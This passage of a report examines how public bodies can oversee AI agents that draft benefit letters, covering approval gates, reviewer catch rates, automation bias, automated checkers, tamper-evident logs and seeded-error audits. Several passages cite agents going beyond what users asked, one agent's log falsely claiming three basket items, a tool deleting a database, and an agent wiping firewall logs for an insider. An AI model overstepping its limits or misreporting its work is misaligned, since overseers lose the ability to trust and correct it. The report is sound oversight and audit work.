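The main weakness is that the scores are arbitrary. If the agency gave a repayment demand 0.1 instead of 0.2, the agent in the example could send 30 demands before pausing instead of 15, although each letter would be just as harmful. The paper acknowledges that its measures still need to be calibrated against evidence. Adding up the scores is also questionable, because 25 payment notices at 0.04 each count as much as one permission to fire a weapon, which has the maximum score in the paper.

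A budget also does little to prevent a single terrible action. With a limit of 5, an agent could take five completely irreversible actions before the total stopped it, so the most serious actions still need individual approval. The gate should keep the total, because an agent could get its own count wrong.

The agency could make the scores less arbitrary by expressing them in money. With the invented figures used earlier, 1% of demands are wrong and each wrong one leaves a residual loss of £500, so the expected loss is £5 per demand. A budget of £500 would pause the agent after 100 demands. The £500 loss per error would still be an estimate, but the agency could revise it as it learned from complaints and refunds how much wrong letters had cost recipients.

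## Do reviewers catch errors, and can they keep up?

An approval step can hold a letter until a caseworker clicks "approve", but the click doesn't prove that she would have noticed a wrong figure. The calculations so far assume that reviewers catch 60% of the agent's errors. Reviewers in one recent experiment caught roughly that share, but the session was short and more than a third of the agent's actions were out of bounds. A caseworker who reads 150 letters a day, with errors in only one or two, would probably catch a smaller share.

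### Officials and algorithmic advice

Most of the older research concerns programs that predict something, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and leave the decision to an official. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) compared this research with 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other papers that call for human oversight. He concluded that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect.

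Reviewers make mistakes both by accepting a system's output and by overriding it. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often rejected a program's recommendation to release a defendant, which led to more detention. Some of the usual remedies did badly in the studies Green reviewed. Automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the output, and explanations sometimes increased people's trust in wrong recommendations.

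Green mentions an exception. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that staff who screened reports of child abuse and neglect with the help of a risk score overrode many of the scores that were wrong.

A caseworker checking a benefit letter can compare the agent's entry with the wage stated in the cleaner's report, but a judge cannot look up whether a defendant will reoffend. Green's evidence may therefore understate how well reviewers catch errors in simple factual checks. It applies more directly to questions of judgment, such as whether a claimant had a good reason for reporting a job late.

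In three experiments on a public-sector decision, published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others. Participants did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert. In the second experiment, however, they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

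The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find this pattern. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. The researchers suggest the scandal had made officials more alert. None of this shows that the participants were good at catching errors, since someone can trust an algorithm and a human expert equally and miss the mistakes of both.

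The European Commission's research centre ran a larger experiment on discrimination, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. In it, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy each made 12 choices between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. A third of the participants had no AI advice, a third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

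Participants followed the two AIs equally often. Without AI, they had slightly favoured women, but with the generic AI they discriminated against women, despite the warning.

Yet even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm, rather than automation bias. The AI's bias still affected participants' choices, but they followed its advice too rarely to benefit from its accuracy.

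Reviewers at the benefits agency could also reject correct letters. If they rejected 1% of them, they would hold up about 20 a day, more than the 12 wrong letters they stop at a 60% catch rate.

### People supervising AI agents

The closest test of an approval step is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* by Yan (2026), in which 113 people without a professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, and a second relied on an AI model to review them. The third group made standing rules for whether the system should allow, ask about or never permit each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

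The group with standing rules let through 148 of 245 unrequested actions and blocked about 40%. The group that had to approve each action blocked about 60%, which is 20.1 percentage points more, and the AI reviewer blocked about 54%. With groups of this size, the difference between 60% and 54% could be due to chance.

The 60% matches the figure assumed for the benefits agency, but the participants' task was easier than a caseworker's in some ways. They had practised on examples of each kind of action, and they made at most 18 decisions. They also had to recognise an action that nobody had requested, such as an unexpected purchase, whereas in the cleaner's case the action looks entirely normal and only the number is wrong. However, a caseworker has professional training and is accountable for real consequences.

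*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, that used a web-browsing agent. In the first, employees of a large technology company worked with the agent on several tasks. One was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong result. In another task, the agent wrote in its log that it had put three items in a shopping basket. The participant believed this, but the basket contained only two.

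For the last study, the researchers built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors about two-thirds of a standard deviation faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. A clearer screen may therefore save a caseworker time without making her approvals more reliable.

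Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably. The benefits agent's work in the cleaner's case could seem reasonable too. The agent misreads one word, but it opens the right report, finds the right rule and calculates the debt correctly.

### How often users approve

Companies that sell AI agents have collected and published figures on how their customers use the agents. Most of these figures concern software work, where a user can often test the result before relying on it.

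Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the coding agent approve 93% of its permission requests. The company warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But the approval rate alone does not show how carefully users check, since even a perfect reviewer at the benefits agency would approve 99% of letters.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. Part of the rise in sessions without approvals may also come from users learning how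 to switch off the approval requests, which are on by default.

The same publication analyses 998,481 tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers built on its models. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, while 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the calls from limited context and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the 73% as an upper limit. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, and agents that work in many small steps count more heavily.

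A benefits agency would have a much higher share of irreversible actions. If the agent takes about six steps on each report and one of them sends a letter, about 17% of its actions are irreversible. Even if reviewers had to approve only those actions, they would still have to check all 2,000 letters.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request gave the user too little information to make a sensible decision. A routine-looking command, for example, can run a script whose contents the user hasn't seen. All the reports involve damage, so they don't show how often approval prevents it.

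### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when a caseworker approves 400 a week although the cleaner's report says 400 a month. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning, as when a caseworker overlooks a missing appeal deadline because the agent did not flag it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites earlier research in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely more on automated advice.

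Repeated requests for approval make the problem worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares an agent that sends a person five actions a day to review with one that sends five hundred. The second may not be safer, because its reviewer may be too tired to notice the dangerous request among hundreds of harmless ones. The paper supports this argument with a model of reviewers' attention, not an experiment on people. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approval may reflect fatigue more than preference. Software that learned from a caseworker's approvals of letters could therefore treat approvals she gave out of exhaustion as a decision that such letters need no review.

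Rare errors are hard to catch, even for a rested reviewer. At three minutes a letter, a caseworker reads 150 letters in a 7.5-hour working day. If 1% of letters are wrong, she will see no wrong letters on about one day in five. If she approved every letter without reading it, she would be right 99% of the time, and on most days nobody would complain. Errors become harder to catch as agents improve. At an error rate of 0.1%, she would see a wrong letter about once every seven working days.

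Her skills may also decline. Green cites research from as early as 1983 showing that automating part of a job can make the rest harder and weaken people's skills. A caseworker who has calculated benefits for ten years may sense that a debt is too large. After several years of approving the agent's calculations, she may lose that sense, and a new colleague may never acquire it. The agency could slow this decline by having each caseworker process a few reports a week without the agent's help.

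### Two thousand letters a day

At a 60% catch rate, reviewers miss eight of the day's 20 wrong letters. Over 250 working days, 2,000 wrong letters still reach claimants.

The work involved depends on how long each review takes. The costs below assume the same £30 an hour as before.

| Time per letter | Staff hours a day | Full-time caseworkers | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 17 | 2 to 3 | £500 |
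| 3 minutes | 100 | 13 to 14 | £3,000 |
| 10 minutes | 333 | 44 to 45 | £10,000 |

Thirty seconds may be enough to compare one figure with one sentence if both are on the screen, but not to read a long report or check a calculation. Suppose reviewers catch 30% of errors at 30 seconds a letter and 60% at three minutes. The longer review then stops six more wrong letters a day but takes 83 more hours of reviewers' time, or about 14 hours (£417) per extra error caught. That is worth the money if a wrong letter does £800 of harm, but not if it does £50.

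The agency can give some letters more time than others. It normally proposes about 150 repayment demands a day, which are among the letters that can do the most damage. Reviewing each demand for ten minutes would take 25 hours, and reviewing each of the other 1,850 letters for thirty seconds would take about 15 more. The total, about 40 hours, is less than half the time needed to review every letter for three minutes.

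### Which remedies work

In Yan's experiment, standing rules cut the average number of approval requests from 18 to 10.9, but participants blocked fewer of the unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved many of the actions when the system asked. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. The rules also did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them. These results suggest that reducing the number of requests does not by itself make people more careful. They are weaker evidence about fatigue, because 18 requests are hardly enough to tire anyone.

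**Reviewers can record their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer.** A 2021 study, *To Trust or to Think*, reported that "cognitive forcing functions", features that make people think before accepting an AI's advice, can reduce overreliance on AI. *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024) cites the study in discussing deliberate obstacles in AI products. At the benefits agency, a caseworker could read the cleaner's report and enter her wage and pay period before seeing the agent's entry. Software would then compare the two entries.

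This would give the caseworker an ordinary task to complete instead of a rare error to search for. An error would get through only if she and the agent made the same mistake, though an ambiguous report could well mislead both. At one minute per letter, the extra step would take 33 hours a day for all letters but only two and a half hours for the repayment demands. The agency would still need to test it, since a result from another kind of decision may not hold for benefit letters.

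The evidence for workload limits is mostly indirect. Time pressure seems to increase automation bias, so limiting the number of letters per hour should help. A limit is only useful if the agency also hires enough staff or sends fewer letters, because otherwise the queue grows and the pressure returns.

A seeded error is a deliberate mistake that the agency places among real cases and removes before it takes effect. If the agency added 80 wrong letters a day, a caseworker would see about seven wrong letters in every 150 instead of one or two, and she would learn at once which seeded ones she had missed. At three minutes each, the added letters would take four extra staff hours a day to read. There seems to be no published trial of this method with benefit letters written by an AI agent, so its effect on the catch rate is unknown. Reviewers might also learn to spot the seeded errors but remain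 poor at finding real ones.

Feedback on past decisions would help reviewers learn what experience alone does not teach them. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece by researchers in The Parliament Magazine, describes their experiment, in which participants did not learn to disregard poor recommendations despite receiving an explanation of the algorithm and using it over several rounds. In the European Commission's study, professionals complained that they got no feedback on whether their decisions or the AI's were right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of that study, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

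In earlier research, social accountability also reduced automation bias. A caseworker who expects to explain her decision may therefore check more carefully, if her quota leaves her time.

### Must a person always be in the loop?

American officials disagreed about keeping a human in the loop at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026. Ajay Phogat, an adviser to the chief information officer of Customs and Border Protection, said that a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given staff cutbacks and limited support from contractors. He preferred to let the tools do the work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring (MeriTalk, 2026).

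They may differ more in wording than in practice. Phogat did not say that a person must approve every action, and Rojas did not propose leaving agents unsupervised. The choice still matters for a benefits letter, because network monitoring can reveal that an agent has opened a forbidden database, but a letter with a wrong wage looks like normal work. If the agent reports back after sending the letter, the cleaner has already received the demand.

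Anthropic argues against rules that require a person to approve every action, because they would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It wants people to be able to monitor agents and intervene effectively. Anthropic sells agents and so benefits from fewer restrictions, but the evidence on fatigue gives its argument some support. It also cautions that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and review it before release, a caveat that is just as relevant to a benefits agency. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) makes a related criticism of the EU AI Act, arguing that its oversight provisions are poorly suited to systems meant to operate largely without people.

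Green objects to relying on reviewers for a different reason. He worries that a human check gives agencies false confidence in a bad system and shifts the blame to frontline staff. Under his proposal, an agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all, provide evidence that its form of oversight works, and get approval through a public review before using the system. Caseworkers would still have just as many letters to review, but the proposal might prevent the agency from launching an agent that needs 13 people to catch its mistakes.

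Requiring caseworkers to examine all 2,000 letters closely would strain the agency's resources. Reviewing just the 150 repayment demands would need only three or four people, at ten minutes per demand. An agency that cannot staff this review should probably send fewer demands. For the remaining letters, it has several alternatives to individual approval.

#### Approving classes of action

A manager can approve a type of action once, within limits, as in Oklahoma's authority envelope. This saves the most time but suits only actions that require little judgment from the agent.

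Another difficulty, suggested by Yan's results, is that people may be reluctant to commit to a rule in advance. A rule that tells the system to ask every time leaves them with just as many decisions. Fifteen of the unrequested actions that went ahead under standing rules ran automatically because the participant had chosen "allow". An agency has more expertise than these participants and can test a rule on old cases, but it would also apply a bad rule to far more people.

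#### Sampling afterwards

Reading 100 letters a day at ten minutes each takes staff about 17 hours. On average, that sample contains one of the day's 20 wrong letters, and the other 19 go to claimants unchecked. Sampling is therefore a poor way to protect individuals from rare mistakes.

Sampling is better at detecting a sudden change. If a software update raised the error rate from 1% to 10%, the sample would contain about ten wrong letters, and staff would probably notice the same day. Drawing the sample before the letters are printed is more useful, because the agency can then hold back the whole batch.

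#### Automated checkers

A second AI model can review each action before it takes effect. Anthropic tested such a checker on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what a user wanted. The checker missed 17% of them, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. With 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Somebody had already noticed each of these cases, so the sample may leave out the errors that are hardest to see.

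Cursor, whose programming tool deleted PocketOS's database, reports that its checker blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and interrupts users at least once in about 7% of chats. These figures measure how much the checker disturbs people, not how many errors it catches.

Neither company's results transfer directly to a benefits letter. Anthropic's checker looks for dangerous actions that the user did not authorise, but the agency authorised the agent to process the cleaner's report. A checker for the agency would have to compare the report with the entry, and it might misread the same word. Anthropic also advises against replacing careful human review with its checker when the stakes are high.

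The most promising use of a checker is to decide which letters reviewers should read more closely. Suppose it flags 14 of the 20 wrong letters and 100 of the correct ones. Reading these 114 letters for ten minutes each takes 19 hours. About one in eight is wrong, so errors are no longer rare, and reviewers might well catch 12 of the 14. That would match the result of spending three minutes on every letter, in about a fifth of the time. But the other six wrong letters would go out unread unless the agency also briefly checked the rest. All these rates are assumptions that the agency would have to test.

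#### Authority that grows with a proven record

An agency could also start by requiring human approval for every action and relax the requirement as the agent proves reliable. FedScoop's *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*, a commentary by the consultant Gleb Tsipursky, proposes three levels of authority. At the first, the AI only advises. At the second, it takes reversible actions within tight limits. At the third, it can alter important records or write to people outside the agency without review. Before granting the third, the agency would need an independent evaluation, continuous monitoring and tested procedures for responding to incidents.

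The idea is attractive because it makes the agency produce evidence before removing a safeguard, but the evidence has to be extensive. An agent that gets 1% of letters wrong has about a 5% chance of producing 300 correct ones in a row. The record also includes only the errors that somebody found. If reviewers catch 60% of mistakes and find ten in a thousand letters, the real number is probably nearer 17.

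An agent's good record also goes out of date when the supplier replaces the model, because it is evidence about a system the agency no longer uses. The new version should return to a lower level of authority until staff have checked its work. Authority should also depend on the type of action. If an agent has changed ten thousand telephone numbers correctly, that is a good reason to let it change them without approval, but it is almost no evidence that the agent can tell a monthly wage from a weekly one.

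## How can an auditor tell whether the control works?

An auditor needs separate evidence that the control is written into policy, that it operated every time, and that it prevented errors. When asked about human control, the benefits agency will probably provide a policy stating that a caseworker approves every repayment demand. That policy doesn't show whether some letters went out without approval or whether caseworkers approved wrong figures.

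To check the control as designed, an auditor can examine the policy, the list of authorised approvers, and the table of actions the gate should hold. The auditor can also submit a demand in a test copy of the system and see whether the gate stops it.

To show that the control operated every time, the agency has to match each letter sent to a valid approval. The count should start from the printing contractor's records, because a letter that bypassed the gate may be missing from the gate's log. If the contractor printed 2,004 letters and the gate released 2,000, someone has to explain the other four.

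Neither kind of evidence shows that caseworkers notice mistakes. For that, the auditor needs cases in which the right answer is already known.

*Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (Central Digital and Data Office, 2026), a reference model for UK public bodies, scores answers about AI controls on a four-point scale. "We have tested this" scores one point, as would "a human approves every letter". A full score requires evidence, a control linked to that evidence, a named owner and a plan for revising the control.

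### Reconstructing one letter

Suppose the cleaner complains six months after receiving her repayment demand. To find out what went wrong, the auditor needs a log that holds:

- **The proposal:** the agent's tool call, the claimant's report and record as the agent read them, and the versions of the model and its instructions.
- **What the reviewer saw:** the preview as it appeared on her screen, and any documents she opened.
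- **The approver:** her name, and her authority to approve such letters on that day.
- **The times:** when she opened the preview, when she approved it, and when the gate acted.
- **The exact contents:** the letter and record change that took effect, with proof that they match what she approved.
- **The result:** whether the database and the letter service accepted the action.
- **Any reversal:** who found the error and how, what staff corrected, and when they told the cleaner.

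The State of Oklahoma requires most of this for AI agents, including human approvals and denials, errors, overrides, and every record created, changed, sent or deleted. If an agent handles benefits, the log must let an independent third party "reconstruct, replay and evaluate each consequential action".

Oklahoma's list of fields doesn't include what the reviewer saw. Without that record, an auditor can't tell whether a caseworker overlooked the words "a month" or never had them on her screen. The agency should look at her workload if she overlooked them, and fix the preview if it didn't show them.

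To replay an action, the auditor has to step through the recorded requests and results rather than run the agent again. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that an agent may act differently on identical prompts, so a second run might read the cleaner's wage correctly. They also warn that agent logs can be huge, repetitive and loosely structured. One summary line per letter, with links to the details, would be more useful to an auditor than a full transcript of the model's output.

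The log is weak evidence if someone can alter it. In one of the cyber agencies' scenarios, a malicious insider asks a maintenance agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it. Besides denying agents write access to logs, Oklahoma wants logs that only accept new entries and reveal tampering, for example through hash chaining. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so if someone changes an entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint in the next one. Someone who controlled the entire log could recalculate the chain, so the agency should give the latest fingerprint to an outside body every day. Even an intact chain doesn't prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it.

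Oklahoma leaves the retention period to the state's existing schedules. A reasonable minimum is the period in which a claimant can dispute a debt or the agency can reopen one. An agency that questions claimants about earnings from five years before, as happened under Robodebt, should keep its own evidence for at least that long.

Long retention conflicts with privacy. A log that holds every claimant's wages and letters for years is a second copy of the benefits database and just as attractive to thieves. The Central Digital and Data Office's principle of using as little personal data as possible covers logs as well as prompts. The agency could keep each letter only in the case file and log its reference number and fingerprint. But a fingerprint can't restore a deleted letter, so the agency would have to keep the case file for as long as the log entry.

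Caseworkers have a privacy interest too, because the log records how long they spend on each letter. Auditors need these times to help detect hurried approvals, but if managers use them to rank staff by speed, the ranking will encourage caseworkers to hurry.

### Six measures

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Valid approvals | Share of irreversible actions taken that had a matching, unexpired approval | Actions wrongly classified as reversible drop out of the count. |
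| Refusal rate | Share of reviewed proposals that reviewers reject or correct | It falls when the agent improves and also when reviewers stop reading. |
| Time per approval | Time from opening the preview to the decision | A screen left open during lunch counts as careful reading. |
| Seeded errors caught | Share of deliberate mistakes that reviewers reject or correct | The mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones. |
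| Time to stop | Time from the order to stop until the agent's last action takes effect | Staff may be ready for a planned drill, and the count may leave out letters already in the print queue. |
| Time to repair | Time from a wrong action until staff have reversed everything they can | It covers only errors that somebody found, and looks shorter if the clock starts at discovery. |

An average review time can hide very short reviews. If a caseworker approves half her letters in nine seconds each and spends just under six minutes on each of the others, her average is three minutes. The auditor should look at the whole range of times, and look at the repayment demands separately.

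A 99% approval rate may mean that the agent makes few errors or that the reviewer is inattentive. Suppose two caseworkers each review 1,000 letters, ten of which are wrong. One refuses the ten wrong letters. The other refuses ten at random so that her refusals look normal, and probably catches none of the errors. Both have a 99% approval rate. If the auditor adds 100 letters with known errors, the careful caseworker may catch most of them, while the other, still refusing ten at random, will catch about one.

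A high refusal rate is also hard to interpret. In Queensland, Australia, cameras with image-recognition software check for drivers who use a phone or don't wear a seatbelt. According to Seniors Discount Club's *AI image recognition technology used to detect traffic offences raises privacy concerns*, a repost of a news report, the software made 208.4 million assessments in 2024 and left 2.7 million for human review. The state issued about 114,000 fines, so only about 4% of the reviewed cases led to one. That may be because the reviewers were careful or because the software flags anything doubtful, and the rate doesn't show how many of the fines were wrong.

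### Testing reviewers with known errors

The most realistic seeded errors are copies of mistakes the agent has made. The auditor can find letters containing such mistakes through complaints and appeals, change the names, and place the copies in the review queue. The gate keeps a hidden list of these test letters and blocks them even if a caseworker approves them. Caseworkers should know that such tests happen, but not which letters are tests.

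The timing of the seeded errors affects the result. Adding a hundred in one day would raise that day's number of wrong letters from 20 to 120, and reviewers would soon notice something unusual. Spreading them over 20 working days would add only five a day.

Suppose reviewers catch 82 of the 100. Their true catch rate could be somewhat higher or lower, because a different hundred errors would give a different count. With p as the share caught and n as the number of seeded errors, a standard formula for the 95% interval is

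(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96. For p = 0.82 and n = 100, the interval runs from about 73% to 88%. If the agent proposes 5,000 wrong actions a year, reviewers would miss somewhere between 600 and 1,300 of them.

If the agency had promised a catch rate of at least 80%, a result of 82% would not show that it had kept its promise. Reviewers would have to catch 88 of the 100 seeded errors before the lower end of the confidence interval rose above 80%. With 400 seeded errors and the same 82% caught, the interval would narrow to between 78% and 85%.

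The formula accounts for chance but not for a poor choice of seeded errors. Suppose 60 of the seeded errors are obvious, such as a missing name, and reviewers catch 58 of them. The other 40 are misread pay periods, and reviewers catch 24. The total is still 82. But if nearly all the agent's real errors are misread pay periods, the relevant catch rate is 60%, with an interval from about 45% to 74%. The auditor should therefore seed errors in roughly the proportions in which they occur, or report the catch rate for each type separately.

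A good team result can also hide one struggling reviewer. If five caseworkers see 20 seeded errors each and catch 19, 19, 18, 18 and 8, the team again catches 82 of 100, but errors in letters that reach the fifth caseworker are much more likely to get through. Twenty errors are too few to estimate anyone's ability precisely, but a score of 8 is low enough to justify finding out whether she has a harder caseload, less time or a worse screen.

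### What a clean sample proves

An auditor may also take a random sample of 300 actions and check that each had a valid approval. If none is missing, the true rate of missing approvals could still be about 1%. At that rate, the chance of drawing 300 actions without finding one is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049,

or about 5%. A useful shortcut is to divide three by the sample size, which gives the highest rate that is still plausible at the 95% level. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, the auditor would need a clean sample of about 3,000.

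For the benefits agency, 1% would mean 20 unapproved letters a day. The agency can avoid this uncertainty by using software to compare all 500,000 of a year's actions with the approvals in the log. Sampling is more useful for questions that need a human reader, such as whether the preview contained the relevant sentence of the claimant's report.

Full comparison is also better than sampling at finding clustered failures. Suppose the gate breaks down for one day and 2,000 letters go out unapproved. They make up 0.4% of the year's letters, and a random sample of 300 has about a 30% chance of missing them all.

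### Registries and public records

Oklahoma keeps a central registry of agents that can act by themselves (Level 3 or above). Each entry names the sponsor and the technical owner, and lists the agent's autonomy level, permitted actions, data sources and current status. Agencies must report changes within five business days and may not deploy such an agent without an entry. They had 90 days to bring agents already in use on 30 July 2026 into compliance or suspend them.

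A benefits agent that waits for approval of every letter would be at Level 2, so the requirements for registration and continuous monitoring don't cover it. This is sensible if reviewers catch the agent's mistakes, but the agent depends on them almost completely and gets less central scrutiny than one that acts alone.

The standard is also inconsistent about periodic reviews. One passage states that the chief information officer "may" review agents at Level 3 or above quarterly and lower-level agents annually, but another states that all agents "shall" have quarterly reviews. The reviews cover each agent's accuracy, permissions and log quality. Agencies must also monitor for "overreliance by users", which comes close to testing reviewers, but the standard doesn't specify how to measure it.

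The UK National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) gives audit committees questions to ask about strategy, data, security, pilots and staff. It lists human oversight of automated decisions among the possible safeguards, and suggests asking whether the organisation manages the risk of overreliance on automation. None of its questions is about how many errors reviewers catch, but a committee could easily add one.

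The Central Digital and Data Office tells services in live use to "audit human review & escalation". It sets no pass mark for reviewers, although it says AI tools used for benefits triage should get at least 92% of test cases right. An agent that only just met this standard could propose 160 wrong actions a day at the benefits agency, so it would matter a great deal whether reviewers caught them.

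British public bodies also publish descriptions of their algorithmic tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports 59 records in May 2025, and *Designing transparency for government AI* reports 125 about a year later. An unofficial count in Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* reached 136 records from 73 bodies in August 2026. A record can help an outsider discover that a tool exists and what role people are supposed to play in it, but not whether they play it well. Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports an evaluation in March 2026, but it concerned public understanding and trust.

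Canadian federal departments must complete an algorithmic impact assessment before they put an automated decision system into use, and publish the result. The assessment is a questionnaire whose score sets the system's impact level under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. Because departments complete it before launch, it can describe the planned human check but can't show how the check performs in daily work.

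United States agencies report on AI systems already in use as well as planned ones. Under memorandum M-25-21, they list their AI uses every year and disclose any waivers of the required safeguards. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, collects the lists in a standard format set out in its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026).

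### What reviews found in 2025 and 2026

The US government's 2025 lists of AI uses cover more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies, 445 of them high-impact. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some required information about safeguards.

AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* tallies the reported safeguards for all 445 high-impact uses. Agencies reported an established human failsafe for 37, operator training for 45, and an appeal process for 16. They left the failsafe field blank for about 71%. A blank field doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing, and some of these uses were not yet in operation. The tally may also omit corrections that agencies published on their own websites in April.

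Those corrections followed a 3 April 2026 deadline for agencies to apply the minimum safeguards to high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs completed the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and withdrew four others from deployment. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither published updated lists nor answered FedScoop's questions.

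A NASA spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's one high-impact AI use had proper safeguards, but NASA's own list showed that monitoring protocols were still in progress and that nobody had completed an independent review. An auditor who relied on the spokesperson's statement would have missed both gaps.

Some agencies removed the high-impact label instead of adding safeguards. The Department of Energy reclassified two deployed uses, and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records system. These changes may have been correct, but they ended the duty to apply the safeguards. Across government, agencies listed 110 uses that would normally be presumed high-impact but that they had decided were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Many explained that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision.

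An agency's explanation that a person is the principal basis for a decision is troubling if that person routinely accepts the AI's answer. FedScoop reports that OMB told agencies to judge the AI's output and risks whether or not a human was involved. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policies, thinks it can be very hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis for a decision. An agency might therefore cite its human check as a reason not to apply the safeguards that could reveal whether the check works.

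The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, found that the Small Business Administration (SBA) published no list of its AI uses until spring 2026, according to FedScoop. The SBA had used AI since at least 2021 and had an internal list of 21 uses in 2024.

Australian federal agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025, but many of these are hard to find or uninformative, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

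The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) covered two systems, one of which was the Queensland traffic cameras. The transport department had governance arrangements for the cameras but none for its AI systems as a whole. Cyber Daily's *QLD's AI cameras failed to make ethical checks* (2025) quotes the auditors' finding that the department had not yet done the full ethical risk assessment that state policy required. According to WhichCar, the audit also raised doubts about whether human review was robust enough to ensure fairness before the state issued fines.

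The Queensland audit came closest to assessing the quality of human review, but none of the reported findings in either country includes the share of errors that reviewers caught or a test with deliberately planted errors. The findings mostly concern whether a control exists on paper. A department could correct every reported fault and still not know whether its reviewers would notice an error like the cleaner's wage.

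### After a failed test

The agency should decide before the test what counts as failure and what the consequences will be, because afterwards almost any result can seem acceptable. If the auditor finds even one repayment letter that went out without approval, the gate has a gap of unknown size, and the agency should suspend the agent's access to the letter service until staff have closed the gap. Oklahoma requires platforms that host agents at Level 3 or above to support automatic suspension when predefined triggers occur.

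If the gate works but reviewers miss too many errors, narrowing the agent's permissions may be enough. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend reducing an agent's autonomy and access after failures. The benefits agency could stop the agent from proposing repayment demands while still letting it update telephone numbers.

After a failed test, the agency has to find the people it has already harmed. Suppose the last successful test was 60 working days ago and the agent has since proposed about 9,000 repayment demands. If 1% were wrong, and reviewers caught 60% of those 90 errors, they let 36 through. Rereading all 9,000 demands at ten minutes each would take 1,500 hours. If the test showed that reviewers were especially likely to miss cases where the agent had misread the pay period, staff could start with claimants who had reported monthly pay. Testing every 20 working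 days instead of every 60 would cut the number of demands to search by two-thirds.

While the search continues, the agency should stop collecting the debts in question. The Central Digital and Data Office wants the most serious incidents reported within 24 hours to senior officials responsible for information risk, data protection and AI governance, but the agency should also tell the people affected. In *AI and the Public Sector*, a paper for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026) argues that individuals should not bear the burden of recognising and challenging faulty systems, and proposes periodic audits, compulsory incident reports and an independent oversight body.

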